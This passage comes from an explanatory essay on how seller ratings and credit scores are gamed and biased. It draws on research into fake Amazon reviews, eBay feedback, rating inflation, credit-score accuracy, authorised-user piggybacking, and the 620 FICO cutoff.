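A fake review costs much more on Amazon than a sham purchase does on Taobao, because the goods on Amazon really change hands. In an example from He and colleagues, a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. For each fake review, the seller loses the product and about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission, a total of about $19.40. Each additional genuine sale earns $8 after commission, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A better version that costs $20 to make and sells for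 the same price would need 8.1 extra sales, because the review costs more and each sale earns only $3.

Language models can now write a convincing review for almost nothing. That weakens one defence, because Amazon's filters are more likely to catch reviews by low-paid foreign workers with limited English, according to He and colleagues. But it barely changes the cost of a refunded review, since most of the $19.40 goes on the product. The saving matters more on sites that accept reviews from people who haven't bought anything. Fake reviews there are fabricated records, and writing the text may be most of the work.

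Research assistants followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. When recruitment began, new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Within two to four weeks, ratings had fallen nearly to their starting level, though the products stayed higher in Amazon's search results for longer. After recruitment stopped, sales fell and average ratings dropped below their level before the campaign.

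Sellers often cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused the rise in sales. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used an accident of timing. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. The 74 products that had started recruiting around then got little benefit from their fake reviews, but their sellers had behaved much like the others. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The rank numbers of the unlucky products rose by about 22%, meaning that their sales were slipping, while those of the other products fell by about 16%. Put together, the fake reviews made a product's rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. (The paper's figure of 45.5% is the same gap expressed as a percentage of the lower number.)

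The unlucky products were older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched them with similar products. They also reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, and the difference disappeared, as it should if the purge caused it. The comparison group had only 74 products, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that fake reviews increase sales is fairly strong.

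Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers recruited reviewers. It chose well which ones to delete, but it was slow. Half of the deletions took more than 53 days, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less, so a seller could profit from a review long before Amazon removed it. The products also kept their search positions, so Amazon doesn't seem to have used its search rankings to punish the sellers.

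Fake reviews leave a trace that is hard to remove. Research described by Nautilus found that products with fake reviews get them from a relatively small pool of people. These products therefore share an unusual number of reviewers, which makes them stand out in the network of products and reviewers even when each review looks convincing.

### Who buys fakes?

A high score can become a warning sign if mostly bad sellers buy fakes. But if good newcomers buy them to get noticed, fakes may do little harm and might even help buyers. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that the second outcome is possible in theory. The reasoning resembles older models of advertising by Phillip Nelson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which a seller of good products gains more from a first sale because satisfied customers return or tell their friends.

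The two $25 products show how either seller could be the only one to profit from fake reviews. Suppose a fake review brings in two extra buyers. The cheaply made product earns $16 from them, less than the $19.40 the review costs. The better product earns only $6 at first, and its review costs $24.40, but if each of those buyers leads to four more sales, the total rises to $30. In that case, only the better product's seller gains by buying a fake review. If the review instead brings in four buyers who never buy again or recommend the product, the cheap product makes a profit of $12.60 and the better one loses $12.40, so only the cheap product's seller gains.

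The products that He and colleagues followed had an average rating of 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Earlier fake reviews may have raised the products' average. Their median age was about five months, compared with 15 for competitors, but only 94 of the 1,500 were less than a month old, so most sellers were not trying to get a first review.

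After the campaign ended, the share of one-star reviews rose, and it rose most for the youngest products. Among products listed for less than 60 days when recruitment began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after recruitment ended. This is evidence against the idea that good newcomers were using fakes to get started, because customers should then have kept praising the products. Products with few reviews had a larger increase in sales at first, but they lost it in much the same way as other products.

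He and colleagues conclude that products with fake reviews are mostly low-quality. The evidence supports this but doesn't prove it. Some customers may give one star because they feel misled by the rating, even if the product is no worse than its rivals. A new product with a handful of perfect ratings is also likely to see its average fall as more customers rate it. Under either explanation, buyers still paid for something worse than the score had led them to expect.

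Honest motives are more plausible in the Taobao study. About half of the ordinary clothing shops in the comparison gained no points in a month, so a good new shop might have seen sham purchases as the only way to be noticed. But Xu and colleagues did not measure the quality of what the shops sold, so their data can't show how many were good newcomers.

The Amazon evidence suggests that quality and gaming ability are negatively correlated. In the previous section's model of Goodhart's law, this is the case in which raising the reward damages a score most. But the evidence comes from sellers who recruited reviewers in groups that outsiders could find, and almost none of them were well-known brands. Brands may avoid fake reviews to protect their names, or they may buy them somewhere more private.

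## Do the parties to real transactions report them truthfully?

Most ratings seem to be honest, but they are a biased sample of what happened. Disappointed buyers often leave no feedback, and some people publicly praise work that they criticise in private. Even if a marketplace removed every fake sale, its scores would still be too high, and more inflated for some sellers than for others.

### What silence hides

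Buyers on eBay's US site completed over 44 million transactions in October 2011. They left a negative rating on 0.39% of them and opened a formal dispute on more than 1%, although a dispute takes much more effort than a rating. At least three in five disputes therefore came without a negative rating. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, take this as proof that many bad transactions never show up in the seller's score.

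The percentage of positive ratings ignores unrated sales, so it barely distinguishes sellers. In Nosko and Tadelis's data, the median was 100% and the average was 99.3%. A new buyer would be unlikely to guess that a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth.

Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and 1 negative. Both show 99% positive and a net score of 98. But one made 120 sales and the other 150, so 20 of the first seller's sales and 50 of the second's went unrated. The first seller received positive ratings on 82.5% of sales (99/120), and the second on 66% (99/150). Buyers couldn't calculate these percentages because eBay didn't show how many sales a seller had made.

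Nosko and Tadelis call this measure "effective percent positive". It averaged 64% and had a correlation of only 0.2 with the percentage that eBay displayed. Many satisfied buyers never rate anything, so a single missing rating is weak evidence that a buyer was unhappy. Across many sales, though, sellers with a higher effective percentage were less likely to receive a negative rating, a dispute or a low star rating, even after the researchers controlled for price, product category and the displayed scores.

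*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) estimated how many silent buyers were unhappy, using 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers and sellers rated each other at the time, so the seller's rating gave a clue about transactions the buyer didn't rate. Buyers stayed silent in 26% of the transactions that sellers rated positive and about 70% of those that sellers rated negative. Part of that gap arose because most of the sellers' negative ratings were for buyers who never paid and so had little to review.

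The researchers then looked for the mix of experiences and reporting habits most likely to have produced the observed pattern of ratings and silences. They assumed that traders either report honestly or say nothing. Applied to 1,000 transactions, their basic estimates for buyers give these results:

| Buyer's experience | Transactions | Share of buyers who report it | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 815 | 82% | 672 positive |
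| Mildly dissatisfied | 174 | 2% | 3 neutral |
| Very dissatisfied | 11 | 41% | 4 or 5 negative |

About 99% of the ratings are positive, although more than 18% of the buyers were dissatisfied. A fuller model, which also uses the order and timing of the ratings, estimates that 79% of the buyers were satisfied.

Most of the dissatisfaction was mild, and some came from buyers who misunderstood how eBay works, so it doesn't follow that sellers behaved badly in a fifth of transactions. But the estimates suggest a score gives sellers very little reason to avoid mildly disappointing buyers. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, losing a good record cost a seller 25.8. Even if a single neutral rating destroyed the whole record, a seller who packed a lens a little carelessly would risk an expected loss of only about 0.4.

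Dellarocas and Wood recommend showing on every trader's profile how many of their transactions received no rating. Nosko and Tadelis disagree, because sellers would then pester customers who hadn't rated them. One seller has already telephoned a buyer with threats after a negative rating, and another sued. Nosko and Tadelis would rather hide the measure and use it to rank search results. Hiding it protects the measure but makes it hard to defend as a basis for sanctions, since a seller can't dispute a penalty based on ratings that customers didn't leave.

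### An experiment with search results

From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, eBay moved sellers with more positive ratings per sale up the search results for a random 10% of its American traffic. Nosko and Tadelis compared about 1.26 million users who saw only the new ranking with 11.5 million who saw only the usual one. Within 180 days, 61.9% of the first group had bought on eBay again, compared with 61.6% of the second.

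The difference of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about 3,800 extra returning customers. It shrinks to 0.1 points after adjusting for users' past purchases and their searches during the experiment, but remains statistically significant. The effect is small partly because the new ranking hardly changed whom people bought from. The average effective percentage of the chosen sellers rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%. The adjusted effect is about 0.16 percentage points per point of seller quality, close to the 0.14 the researchers found by following 935,000 new buyers for up to three and a half years.

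The ranking mattered more to newcomers than to eBay's most experienced users. Among users with four or fewer past purchases, the share who returned rose by 0.25 points, while among those with 60 or more it rose by a negligible 0.03. A bad third purchase may put a newcomer off the whole site, whereas someone with 60 purchases has a settled opinion of eBay. Users who saw the new ranking were just as likely as other users to buy something during the experiment, so eBay didn't lose immediate sales by promoting better sellers.

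The results also show a weakness in the incentive ratings give sellers. When a disappointed buyer leaves eBay without posting a negative rating, the seller keeps a clean record. eBay and its other sellers bear most of the loss, because buyers seldom return to the same seller anyway.

### Retaliation and traded praise

When ratings are mutual and public, a buyer who complains can expect a negative rating in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when each rating became visible as soon as it was posted. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and only 51% of those who hadn't.

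The ratings also tended to agree, but much more closely when the seller rated second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlation was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. If the ratings agreed only because a bad transaction annoys both sides, the order shouldn't matter. Sellers also retaliated quickly. When a seller left a negative rating after the buyer had rated, the median delay was 0.77 days if the buyer's rating was negative and 2.98 days if it was positive.

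Retaliation hurt because ratings received as a buyer and as a seller counted towards the same score, and about 65% of traders had been both. Retaliating also helped sellers, because future customers could see in a seller's history that the seller had retaliated against people who complained. And because the two sides could agree to withdraw their ratings, a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw that rating if the buyer did the same.

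But reciprocity also encourages people to report good transactions. An eBay seller would often give a buyer a positive rating, tell them so, and ask for one in return. On Amazon's German site, where the public sees only buyers' ratings of sellers, buyers rated about 36% of transactions, according to a small survey of sellers. That is roughly half the rate on eBay. A marketplace that stops buyers and sellers from trading praise may therefore have less information about honest sellers.

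One remedy is to keep both ratings hidden until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed. The freelance programming site RentACoder adopted this blind system in May 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so people largely stopped echoing each other's ratings. Average ratings should also have fallen if fear of retaliation had been the main thing holding back complaints, but they didn't change significantly.

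The Brazilian marketplace MercadoLivre also used blind ratings, and 18.7% of the ratings its buyers gave were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site. Blind ratings may have made buyers more candid, but Brazil's postal and payment services may also have given them more to complain about. RentACoder is the better test because ratings on the same site can be compared before and after the change. Bolton and colleagues also ran laboratory markets, where they could hold the trading rules constant, and found that changing how feedback flows can lead to more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade.

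eBay chose a different remedy in 2007. It kept the public ratings and added detailed ones that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't trace to a particular customer. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, followed 141,138 sellers who first listed something on eBay in March 2011. Over the next year, buyers gave low anonymous marks on 2.2% of these sellers' transactions and neutral or negative public ratings on 1.6%, so some were still more candid when the seller couldn't identify them.

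By then, eBay had also banned sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, a change it made in 2008. Economists who studied the ban disagree about how it helped. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) conclude that sellers behaved better once buyers could complain without risking a negative rating in return. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan put more weight on bad sellers losing trade to good ones. The two effects are easy to confuse because a bad seller can lose most of their customers without closing the account. To separate them, a researcher has to check both whether the same sellers improved and whether their shares of sales changed. Either effect would be good for buyers, but only improvement by the same sellers would show that ratings change conduct.

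Most complaints still did not appear in ratings after the ban. The gap Nosko and Tadelis found between disputes and negative ratings existed in 2011, three years after the ban stopped sellers from retaliating with ratings.

### Sparing the person being rated

People may also avoid giving a bad rating because it harms the person rated. In *Reputation Inflation* (2019), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Employers' average rating of freelancers rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces: another freelance site, a home-sharing service, a rental market for durable goods and a market for local services. None of the five let people see the other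 side's rating before giving their own.

Ratings may have risen because the freelancers were getting better. To check, the researchers trained a program on reviews from the earliest quarter to predict a review's stars from its text, then applied it to later reviews. If standards had stayed the same, the predicted ratings should have risen as much as the actual ones. Actual ratings rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted rating reached only 4.25. Judging by the text, better work therefore explains 0.29 stars of the increase. The other 0.61, or 68%, is inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars for the same satisfaction.

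Inflation accounted for 57% of the increase, according to a program trained on a later, larger set of reviews. A simpler comparison of identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 gave 52% for that period. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015 (Filippas, Horton and Golden 2020, a later version of the paper). If the language of reviews has become inflated too, all these estimates are too low. The share depends on the method, and the published version, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), attributes "much of" the increase to inflation.

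Employers on the marketplace were also more critical in private than in public. In April 2013, the marketplace began asking them whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show their answers to anyone outside the company. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Very few employers gave a favorable answer in private and a low rating in public.

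This is a problem for Dellarocas and Wood's assumption that people who report do so honestly. If some of the positive ratings on eBay were also insincere, even more buyers were dissatisfied than their estimate suggests. But the private answers support their view that dissatisfied people are more likely to stay silent. In *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), an earlier version of the study, Filippas and colleagues found that privately dissatisfied employers were far more likely to leave no public rating.

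From June 2014, the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, average private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly. In March 2015, the marketplace started publishing each freelancer's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who gave which score.

The scores began to rise at once, although the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. If they kept rising at the estimated rate of 0.011 points a month, the average would go from 9.1 to the maximum of 10 in about seven years, but they might level off first, as the public ratings did near the top of their scale. Employers became more generous even though freelancers couldn't identify them, which suggests that they didn't want to hurt the freelancers' prospects. Some may still have feared that a bad score would be traced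 to them.

Filippas and colleagues turn this reluctance into a simple model. An employer who has received bad work gains *b* from being honest. A bad rating costs the freelancer Δw in future pay, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, either as guilt or as trouble from the freelancer. The employer is honest only if

b > c × Δw

Suppose that half of all freelancers succeed at 90% of jobs and the other half at 50%, and that pay equals the expected success rate. If all employers are honest, a freelancer can expect to earn 0.76 after a good rating and 0.57 after a bad one, so the difference, Δw, is 0.19. An employer who cares half as much about that loss as the freelancer does will give false praise unless honesty is worth more than 0.095 to them. As more employers give false praise, a good rating means less. If nearly all of them do, expected pay after a good rating falls to 0.70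 and Δw to 0.13.

In the model, then, lying reduces the harm that an honest bad rating does, and inflation slows down. This fits the way ratings levelled off. But Filippas and colleagues also give an explanation in which the harm increases: once almost everyone has five stars, four stars starts to look like a bad rating. The model cannot represent that change because it has only two possible ratings.

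Because ratings stop at five stars, an authority can't correct for inflation by raising its cut-off, as it could if ratings had no upper limit and inflation raised them all equally. When 85% of jobs get the maximum, no cut-off can separate the excellent work among them from the merely acceptable. The problem is worst where the rater deals with a person whose income depends on the rating. Ratings of films and other products tend to be lower and more varied.

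### How many ratings reveal a seller's type?

Biased ratings can still be informative to someone who understands the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl asked 1,000 American online shoppers what they expected from eBay sellers. On average, they thought that 69% of new sellers were high quality, and that a high-quality seller gives a good experience 88% of the time and a "not-so-good" one 49% of the time. The researchers combined these answers with eBay data to estimate how often buyers report good and bad experiences.

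In their model, buyers are more likely to leave a rating when the purchase teaches them something new about the seller. For a seller's first sale, the estimates imply that a buyer leaves a rating 77% of the time after a good experience and 19% after a bad one. A positive rating raises the estimated chance that the seller is high-quality from 69% to 80%, and a negative one lowers it to 34%. If the buyer leaves no rating, the chance falls from 69% to 56%, so an unrated sale lowers a new seller's standing slightly more than a positive rating raises it.

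In simulations, an observer who made full use of this information identified the seller's type correctly 95% of the time after 25 sales, which produced about 17 ratings. If buyers reported bad experiences as readily as good ones, the observer would learn the seller's type almost as fast as if buyers rated every sale.

This is a best case because the simulated observer sees every unrated sale and knows exactly how reporting habits differ. eBay's buyers saw only the ratings. eBay could come closer to the ideal because it has the full list of sales, but a bank that relied on the public score could not.

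The two types are also very different. An authority trying to distinguish sellers who satisfy 95% of buyers from equally common ones who satisfy 90% would need roughly 300 sales per seller to be right 95% of the time, even if every buyer reported honestly. Many sellers never make that many sales. Those in the study averaged 24 in their first year.

Ratings also influence one another. Hui and colleagues studied negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later withdrew. Sales that the seller had completed before the mistaken rating appeared, but that buyers rated afterwards, were about one percentage point more likely to get a negative rating than sales rated before the mistake. That is a large effect, since only 2.6% of all ratings were neutral or negative. The seller couldn't have changed how they handled these orders in response, so the mistake seems to have changed what buyers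 reported.

The researchers think this happens because a complaint makes buyers less sure about the seller, so each feels that their own bad experience is more worth sharing. It may also be easier to complain when someone else already has. Either way, deleting a mistaken rating doesn't fully repair a score, because the complaints it prompted remain. An appeals process that examines each entry separately would miss them, since each describes a real purchase that left the buyer dissatisfied.

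### Paying for feedback

Marketplaces can try to get more people to leave ratings by paying them. Filippas and colleagues point out that this would be expensive for a large platform, since the cost grows with the number of transactions. The Chinese marketplace Taobao instead let sellers promise buyers a rebate for informative feedback, whether positive or negative.

Unlike the refunded reviews on Amazon, this scheme doesn't require the buyer to praise the product. A seller who expects complaints has little reason to pay for more of them, so offering a rebate can be a sign of quality. Lingfang Li, Steven Tadelis and Xiaolan Zhou studied the scheme in 2020 and found that products with rebates sold better and tended to come from better sellers.

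For example, suppose the camera seller offers £1 for feedback and 100 more customers respond. If 95 are satisfied, the seller gets 95 good ratings and 5 bad ones for £100. A careless competitor who satisfies only 70 would pay the same for 70 good ratings and 30 bad ones. But this works only if customers are candid, and some may feel that they owe a good rating to a seller who has just given them money. Payment also does little about guilt, because it encourages people to leave ratings, and the employers who privately said "definitely not" but publicly gave four stars or more had already left them.

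## How well have credit scores held up once borrowers and lenders worked to them?

American credit scores kept ranking borrowers in roughly the right order of risk through the rise and collapse of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit or on riskier terms. But they were a poor guide to how many of those borrowers would default. Some borrowers raised their scores without becoming safer, but the mortgage evidence points more to lenders, who took other risks when a borrower's score was high enough.

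### Ranking borrowers and predicting losses

Suppose 2% of borrowers who score 700 default in a normal year, and 6% of those who score 640. If a recession triples both rates, to 6% and 18%, the score still ranks the safer borrowers first, but a lender that set its interest rates to cover losses of 2% no longer charges enough to cover its losses. The credit bureau TransUnion promises only the ranking, and describes scores as showing consumers' risk relative to other consumers.

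Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015), in *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, tested whether borrowers with higher FICO scores were less likely to fall behind, using more than seven million subprime mortgages made between 2000 and 2006. They grouped the loans by FICO score and estimated what share of each group would go two years without falling 90 days behind. They then compared each group with the one just below it among loans made in the same year, so that both faced the same economy. The table shows how many percentage points larger that share was in the higher-scoring group, before and after adjusting for loan terms and local economic conditions.

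| Scores compared | 2000 loans | 2006 loans | 2000, adjusted | 2006, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540–579 with below 540 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 580–619 with 540–579 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 620–659 with 580–619 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 740 and over with 700–739 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Before the adjustment, a higher score became a weaker sign of better repayment at the bottom of the scale. Among loans made in 2006, borrowers who scored 580 to 599 did slightly worse than those who scored 560 to 579. This happened because lenders increasingly let people with higher scores borrow on riskier terms. Other things being equal, people who borrowed an extra 10% of the home's value had scores about 3 points higher in 2000 and 9 points higher in 2006. Lenders accepted small deposits or missing proof of income from people with higher scores, but the higher scores did not fully offset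 the added risk.

The adjusted gaps grew, but that doesn't mean the score was getting better. If every group's default rate doubles, the gap between two groups also doubles, while the ratio of their rates stays the same. After the adjustments, borrowers who scored 620 to 659 defaulted at 0.59 times the rate of those below 540 on loans from 2000, 0.42 times on loans from 2004, and 0.53 times on loans from 2006. By this measure, the score separated borrowers better until 2004 and then returned to roughly its 2000 level, which fits Bhardwaj and Sengupta's conclusion that its ranking was fairly stable.

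They also looked for manipulation, because press reports in 2008 had described people raising their scores without becoming better borrowers. They reasoned that manipulation would be most common at low scores and late in the boom, so it should have made the adjusted ranking less accurate there. The ranking did not deteriorate, and scores in the general population hardly changed over the period. But in a sample this large, only widespread manipulation would be visible. The data also cover only securitised loans, which lenders had packaged and sold to investors.

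### Who gets the wrong score?

A score's ranking of borrowers can be stable and still be mediocre. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compares a widely used score with a machine-learning model fitted to the credit files of a million American households. Both predict whether someone will fall 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. Given one person who will default and one who won't, the score ranks the safer one higher about 86% of the time, and the model does so 91% of the time.

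Lenders sort scores into five bands, from deep subprime to super prime. Albanesi and Vamossy report that the score puts 41% of consumers in the wrong band, meaning a different one from the band their model would choose. Among people with subprime scores, 17% of those the model placed one band higher defaulted, compared with 48% of those it left in subprime.

But the 41% figure makes the score sound worse than it is. The near-prime band, where 70% of borrowers are misclassified, runs only from 601 to 660, so a modest change in rank can move someone out of it. By the paper's figures, only about 5% of all consumers would move by more than one band.

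The score is less accurate for some groups than for others. Among the poorest fifth of consumers, it ranks a pair correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 87% among everyone else. For the model, the figures are 86% and 91%. The score also does worse for people under 30 and for people in mainly Black or Hispanic areas. One cause is the thin file, which Albanesi and Vamossy define as a credit history shorter than ten years or one with fewer than three types of credit. About 93% of the poorest fifth have thin files, compared with 39% of the rest. The conventional score also gives more weight than the model does to the length of a history and to recent applications, which counts against people who are just starting to borrow. Low-income people who went on to repay would gain about 33 points if the model ranked them instead.

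The result for race is less certain. Credit files don't record race, so Albanesi and Vamossy inferred it from ZIP codes. When they matched the files to mortgage records that include race, Black and Hispanic borrowers lost an average of about 5 points under the model. But mortgage holders are an unusual group, because having a mortgage tends to raise their conventional score.

*Credit Access in the United States*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that Black people and people from low-income families have significantly lower credit scores by age 25. That gap alone doesn't show that the scores are inaccurate, since it could reflect real differences in later repayment. Albanesi and Vamossy, by contrast, find a difference in accuracy, with the score worse at telling good risks from bad within the groups that already have trouble borrowing.

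Some credit scores are wrong because the borrower's credit file contains errors. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported on about 1,000 people who had checked their files at the three national credit bureaus. One in five got at least one error corrected, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to give them worse loan terms. Even when there are no errors, the bureaus hold somewhat different information, so the same borrower can have three different FICO scores. If those scores are near a lender's cut-off, the lender's decision may depend on which bureau it used.

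Changes in reporting rules can move millions of scores at once. In 2020, the US pandemic relief law required lenders that agreed to postpone payments to keep reporting an account as current if it had been current before. Federal student loan payments were paused until 2023, and for a year after they resumed, missed payments stayed out of the credit files. When delinquencies reappeared in early 2025, more than two million borrowers lost over 100 points, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Many had stopped paying months earlier, but their 2024 scores did not reflect the missed payments.

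### Borrowing someone else's history

The easiest way to get a good credit history is to be added to the credit card account of a relative who has one. A cardholder can add another person as an authorised user, who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's whole history then appears in the new user's file, including the years before that person joined. Becoming an authorised user just to improve a credit score is called piggybacking.

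A rule meant to help married women makes it hard for scoring companies to ignore these accounts. In the 1970s many women couldn't get credit because lenders had reported couples' accounts under the husband's name only. Since 1975, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorised user, and to consider them when that spouse applies for a loan. But lenders generally report all authorised users without noting which ones are spouses, so a scoring company can't count the spouses and exclude the strangers.

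By 2007, companies were selling places as authorized users on strangers' credit card accounts. The customer paid a fee, part of which went to the cardholder, and received neither a card nor the account number. The payments that counted toward the customer's score were real, but someone else had made them.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much a customer could gain. They added one excellent account to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They scored the records with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. Its scores are percentiles, so someone who scores 40 ranks above about 40% of people.

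The average score rose by 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old started at an average of 37.9 and gained 22.4 points, while people with no more than two accounts of their own went from an average of 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. The trick worked much less well for people with a bad record than for people with a short one. Only 7.9% of subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies reached near prime, compared with 46.8% of those with few accounts.

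These gains are close to the maximum, because the added account was much better than most. They also don't show how many people bought such an account. In 2007 the credit rating agency Fitch Ratings pointed to authorised-user accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on their mortgages. By itself, this is weak evidence that those borrowers had bought the accounts, because more than a third of everyone in the Federal Reserve sample had one.

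Avery and colleagues then rebuilt the scoring model without authorised-user accounts. Its ability to separate good borrowers from bad fell very slightly, from 57.1 to 57.0 on a standard measure. The loss was larger for people with few accounts of their own. So being on a relative's account helps predict repayment, perhaps because families support each other or because the authorised user pays the bills. But these records date from 2003, before the trade in authorised-user places became visible. A history rented from a stranger should predict much less, and a model fitted to family accounts would still give it the same weight as a relative's.

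The original reason for the rule has also weakened. Married women in the sample averaged 16.69 accounts of their own, and married men averaged 16.72. Dropping authorised-user accounts from the model lowered the scores of people who had them by 0.3 points on average, though those with few other accounts lost about 5 points. VantageScore, FICO's main competitor, leaves these accounts out, and FICO has reduced their weight.

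Parents who add their children to their credit cards may distort scores more than strangers who sell places on theirs. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who analysed 16 years of credit records, call the advantage these children get "nepo credit" (Money, 2026). About 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users of someone else's card, nearly twice the share in 2010. Those on a family member's card start with scores about 30 points higher than other people their age. They are also 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 percentage points more likely to get a mortgage.

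The authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind than people who had the same score without this help. For those who had inherited the longest histories, the gap was 1.7 to 1.9 points. After a few years their scores dropped to a level that better matched their conduct. By then many had borrowed on the better terms, which the researchers estimate save about $13,265 in interest on a $350,000 mortgage.

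This result is compatible with Avery and colleagues' finding that authorised-user accounts slightly improve predictions. Such an account can help predict whether a young borrower will repay and still raise the borrower's score too much. The remedy is then to give these accounts less weight instead of removing them. FICO did this, although the newer study suggests that the scores lenders use still give them too much weight.

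### Trying to earn a better score

Other borrowers try to build a record of their own with a credit-builder loan. The lender usually keeps the money in a locked account while the borrower repays in instalments, then hands it over at the end. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues randomly encouraged some people to take one and found no average effect on credit scores. The loans led some borrowers to miss payments on existing debts because they couldn't manage even a small extra bill.

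The borrowers were using the loan to produce real evidence of their reliability, so this failure was not gaming. The score stayed where it was because some of that evidence was bad.

Prompting people to check their score may do more good. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman report an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Some received messages saying they could look up their FICO score. The borrowers who got the messages made fewer late payments and their scores rose, so the higher scores reflected better conduct.

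### Erased debts and invented borrowers

A borrower with a bad history gains little from piggybacking, so the more useful trick is to remove the bad entries. Under American law, if someone sends a credit bureau an identity-theft report stating that a thief ran up a debt, the bureau has to block the entry within four business days. The speed helps real victims, who may be about to lose a home or a job over a debt they never owed, but it also helps people who lie. In 2022 the FTC sued a credit-repair company that it accused of filing false identity-theft reports to clear its customers' files.

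The removed entries in such a case were true. A borrower can use one form to erase a default, the most informative fact in the file, whereas a seller who stages purchases needs many of them to dilute the bad transactions. An auditor who reads only the remaining entries will find nothing wrong, because they are all accurate.

A fraudster can also invent a borrower, usually by combining a real Social Security number, often a child's, with a made-up name and date of birth. The first application for credit fails, but it can lead a bureau to open a file for the new name. The fraudster then gets a card with a low limit or pays to be added to somebody's old account, pays on time for months or years, and asks for higher limits. Finally, the fraudster uses all the available credit and disappears.

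This is the same pattern as the Silk Road seller who built up a perfect record and then stopped shipping, except that the lender has nobody to pursue. Piggybacking can help with this fraud as well as with getting a slightly better rate, because an invented borrower has the kind of short, thin file that gained about 20 points in the Federal Reserve simulation. The repayments that follow are real, so a formula that rewards repayment will score this borrower highly until the last month. Lenders may then record the loss as an ordinary default, which makes the fraud hard to count.

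### Just above and just below 620

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended FICO scores for mortgage lending in 1995. In their guidelines, they advised lenders to take particular care in examining applications with scores below 620. In 2010, the economists Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig used this cutoff to study whether selling loans makes lenders careless.

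A borrower who scores 621 is almost the same risk as one who scores 619, but lenders could sell the first borrower's loan more easily. Keys and colleagues studied subprime loans made with little proof of the borrower's income. Loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than loans just below it, although their higher scores implied slightly less risk. They concluded that lenders checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

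Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman objected in 2014 that lenders could have had another reason to check applicants below 620 more closely. Checks cost money and are worth more when the applicant looks risky. A lender that follows the guidelines will investigate applicants at 619, turn away the worst of them, and approve applicants at 621 with few questions. Defaults will then jump at 620 even if the lender keeps every loan. Bubb and Kaufman argued that the loan data fit this explanation better, because defaults could jump at a cut-off without a matching jump in the share of loans sold.

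Their objection to using the jump to blame securitisation is strong, but it doesn't show that the score held up. On either account, lenders relaxed their screening at 620, so people just above the line were worse risks than those just below it.

The 620 line also complicates the test for gaming proposed in the section on Goodhart's law, which looks for a cluster of borrowers just above a cut-off who default more than expected. Subprime loans showed both the cluster and the extra defaults. But Keys and colleagues found no cluster at 620 in the scores of the general population, so there is little reason to think borrowers had pushed themselves over the line. Lenders had produced the pattern by deciding whom to check. Before blaming borrowers for such a pattern, an authority would need the scores of everyone who might have applied, not only those who got loans.

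### Loans made to be sold

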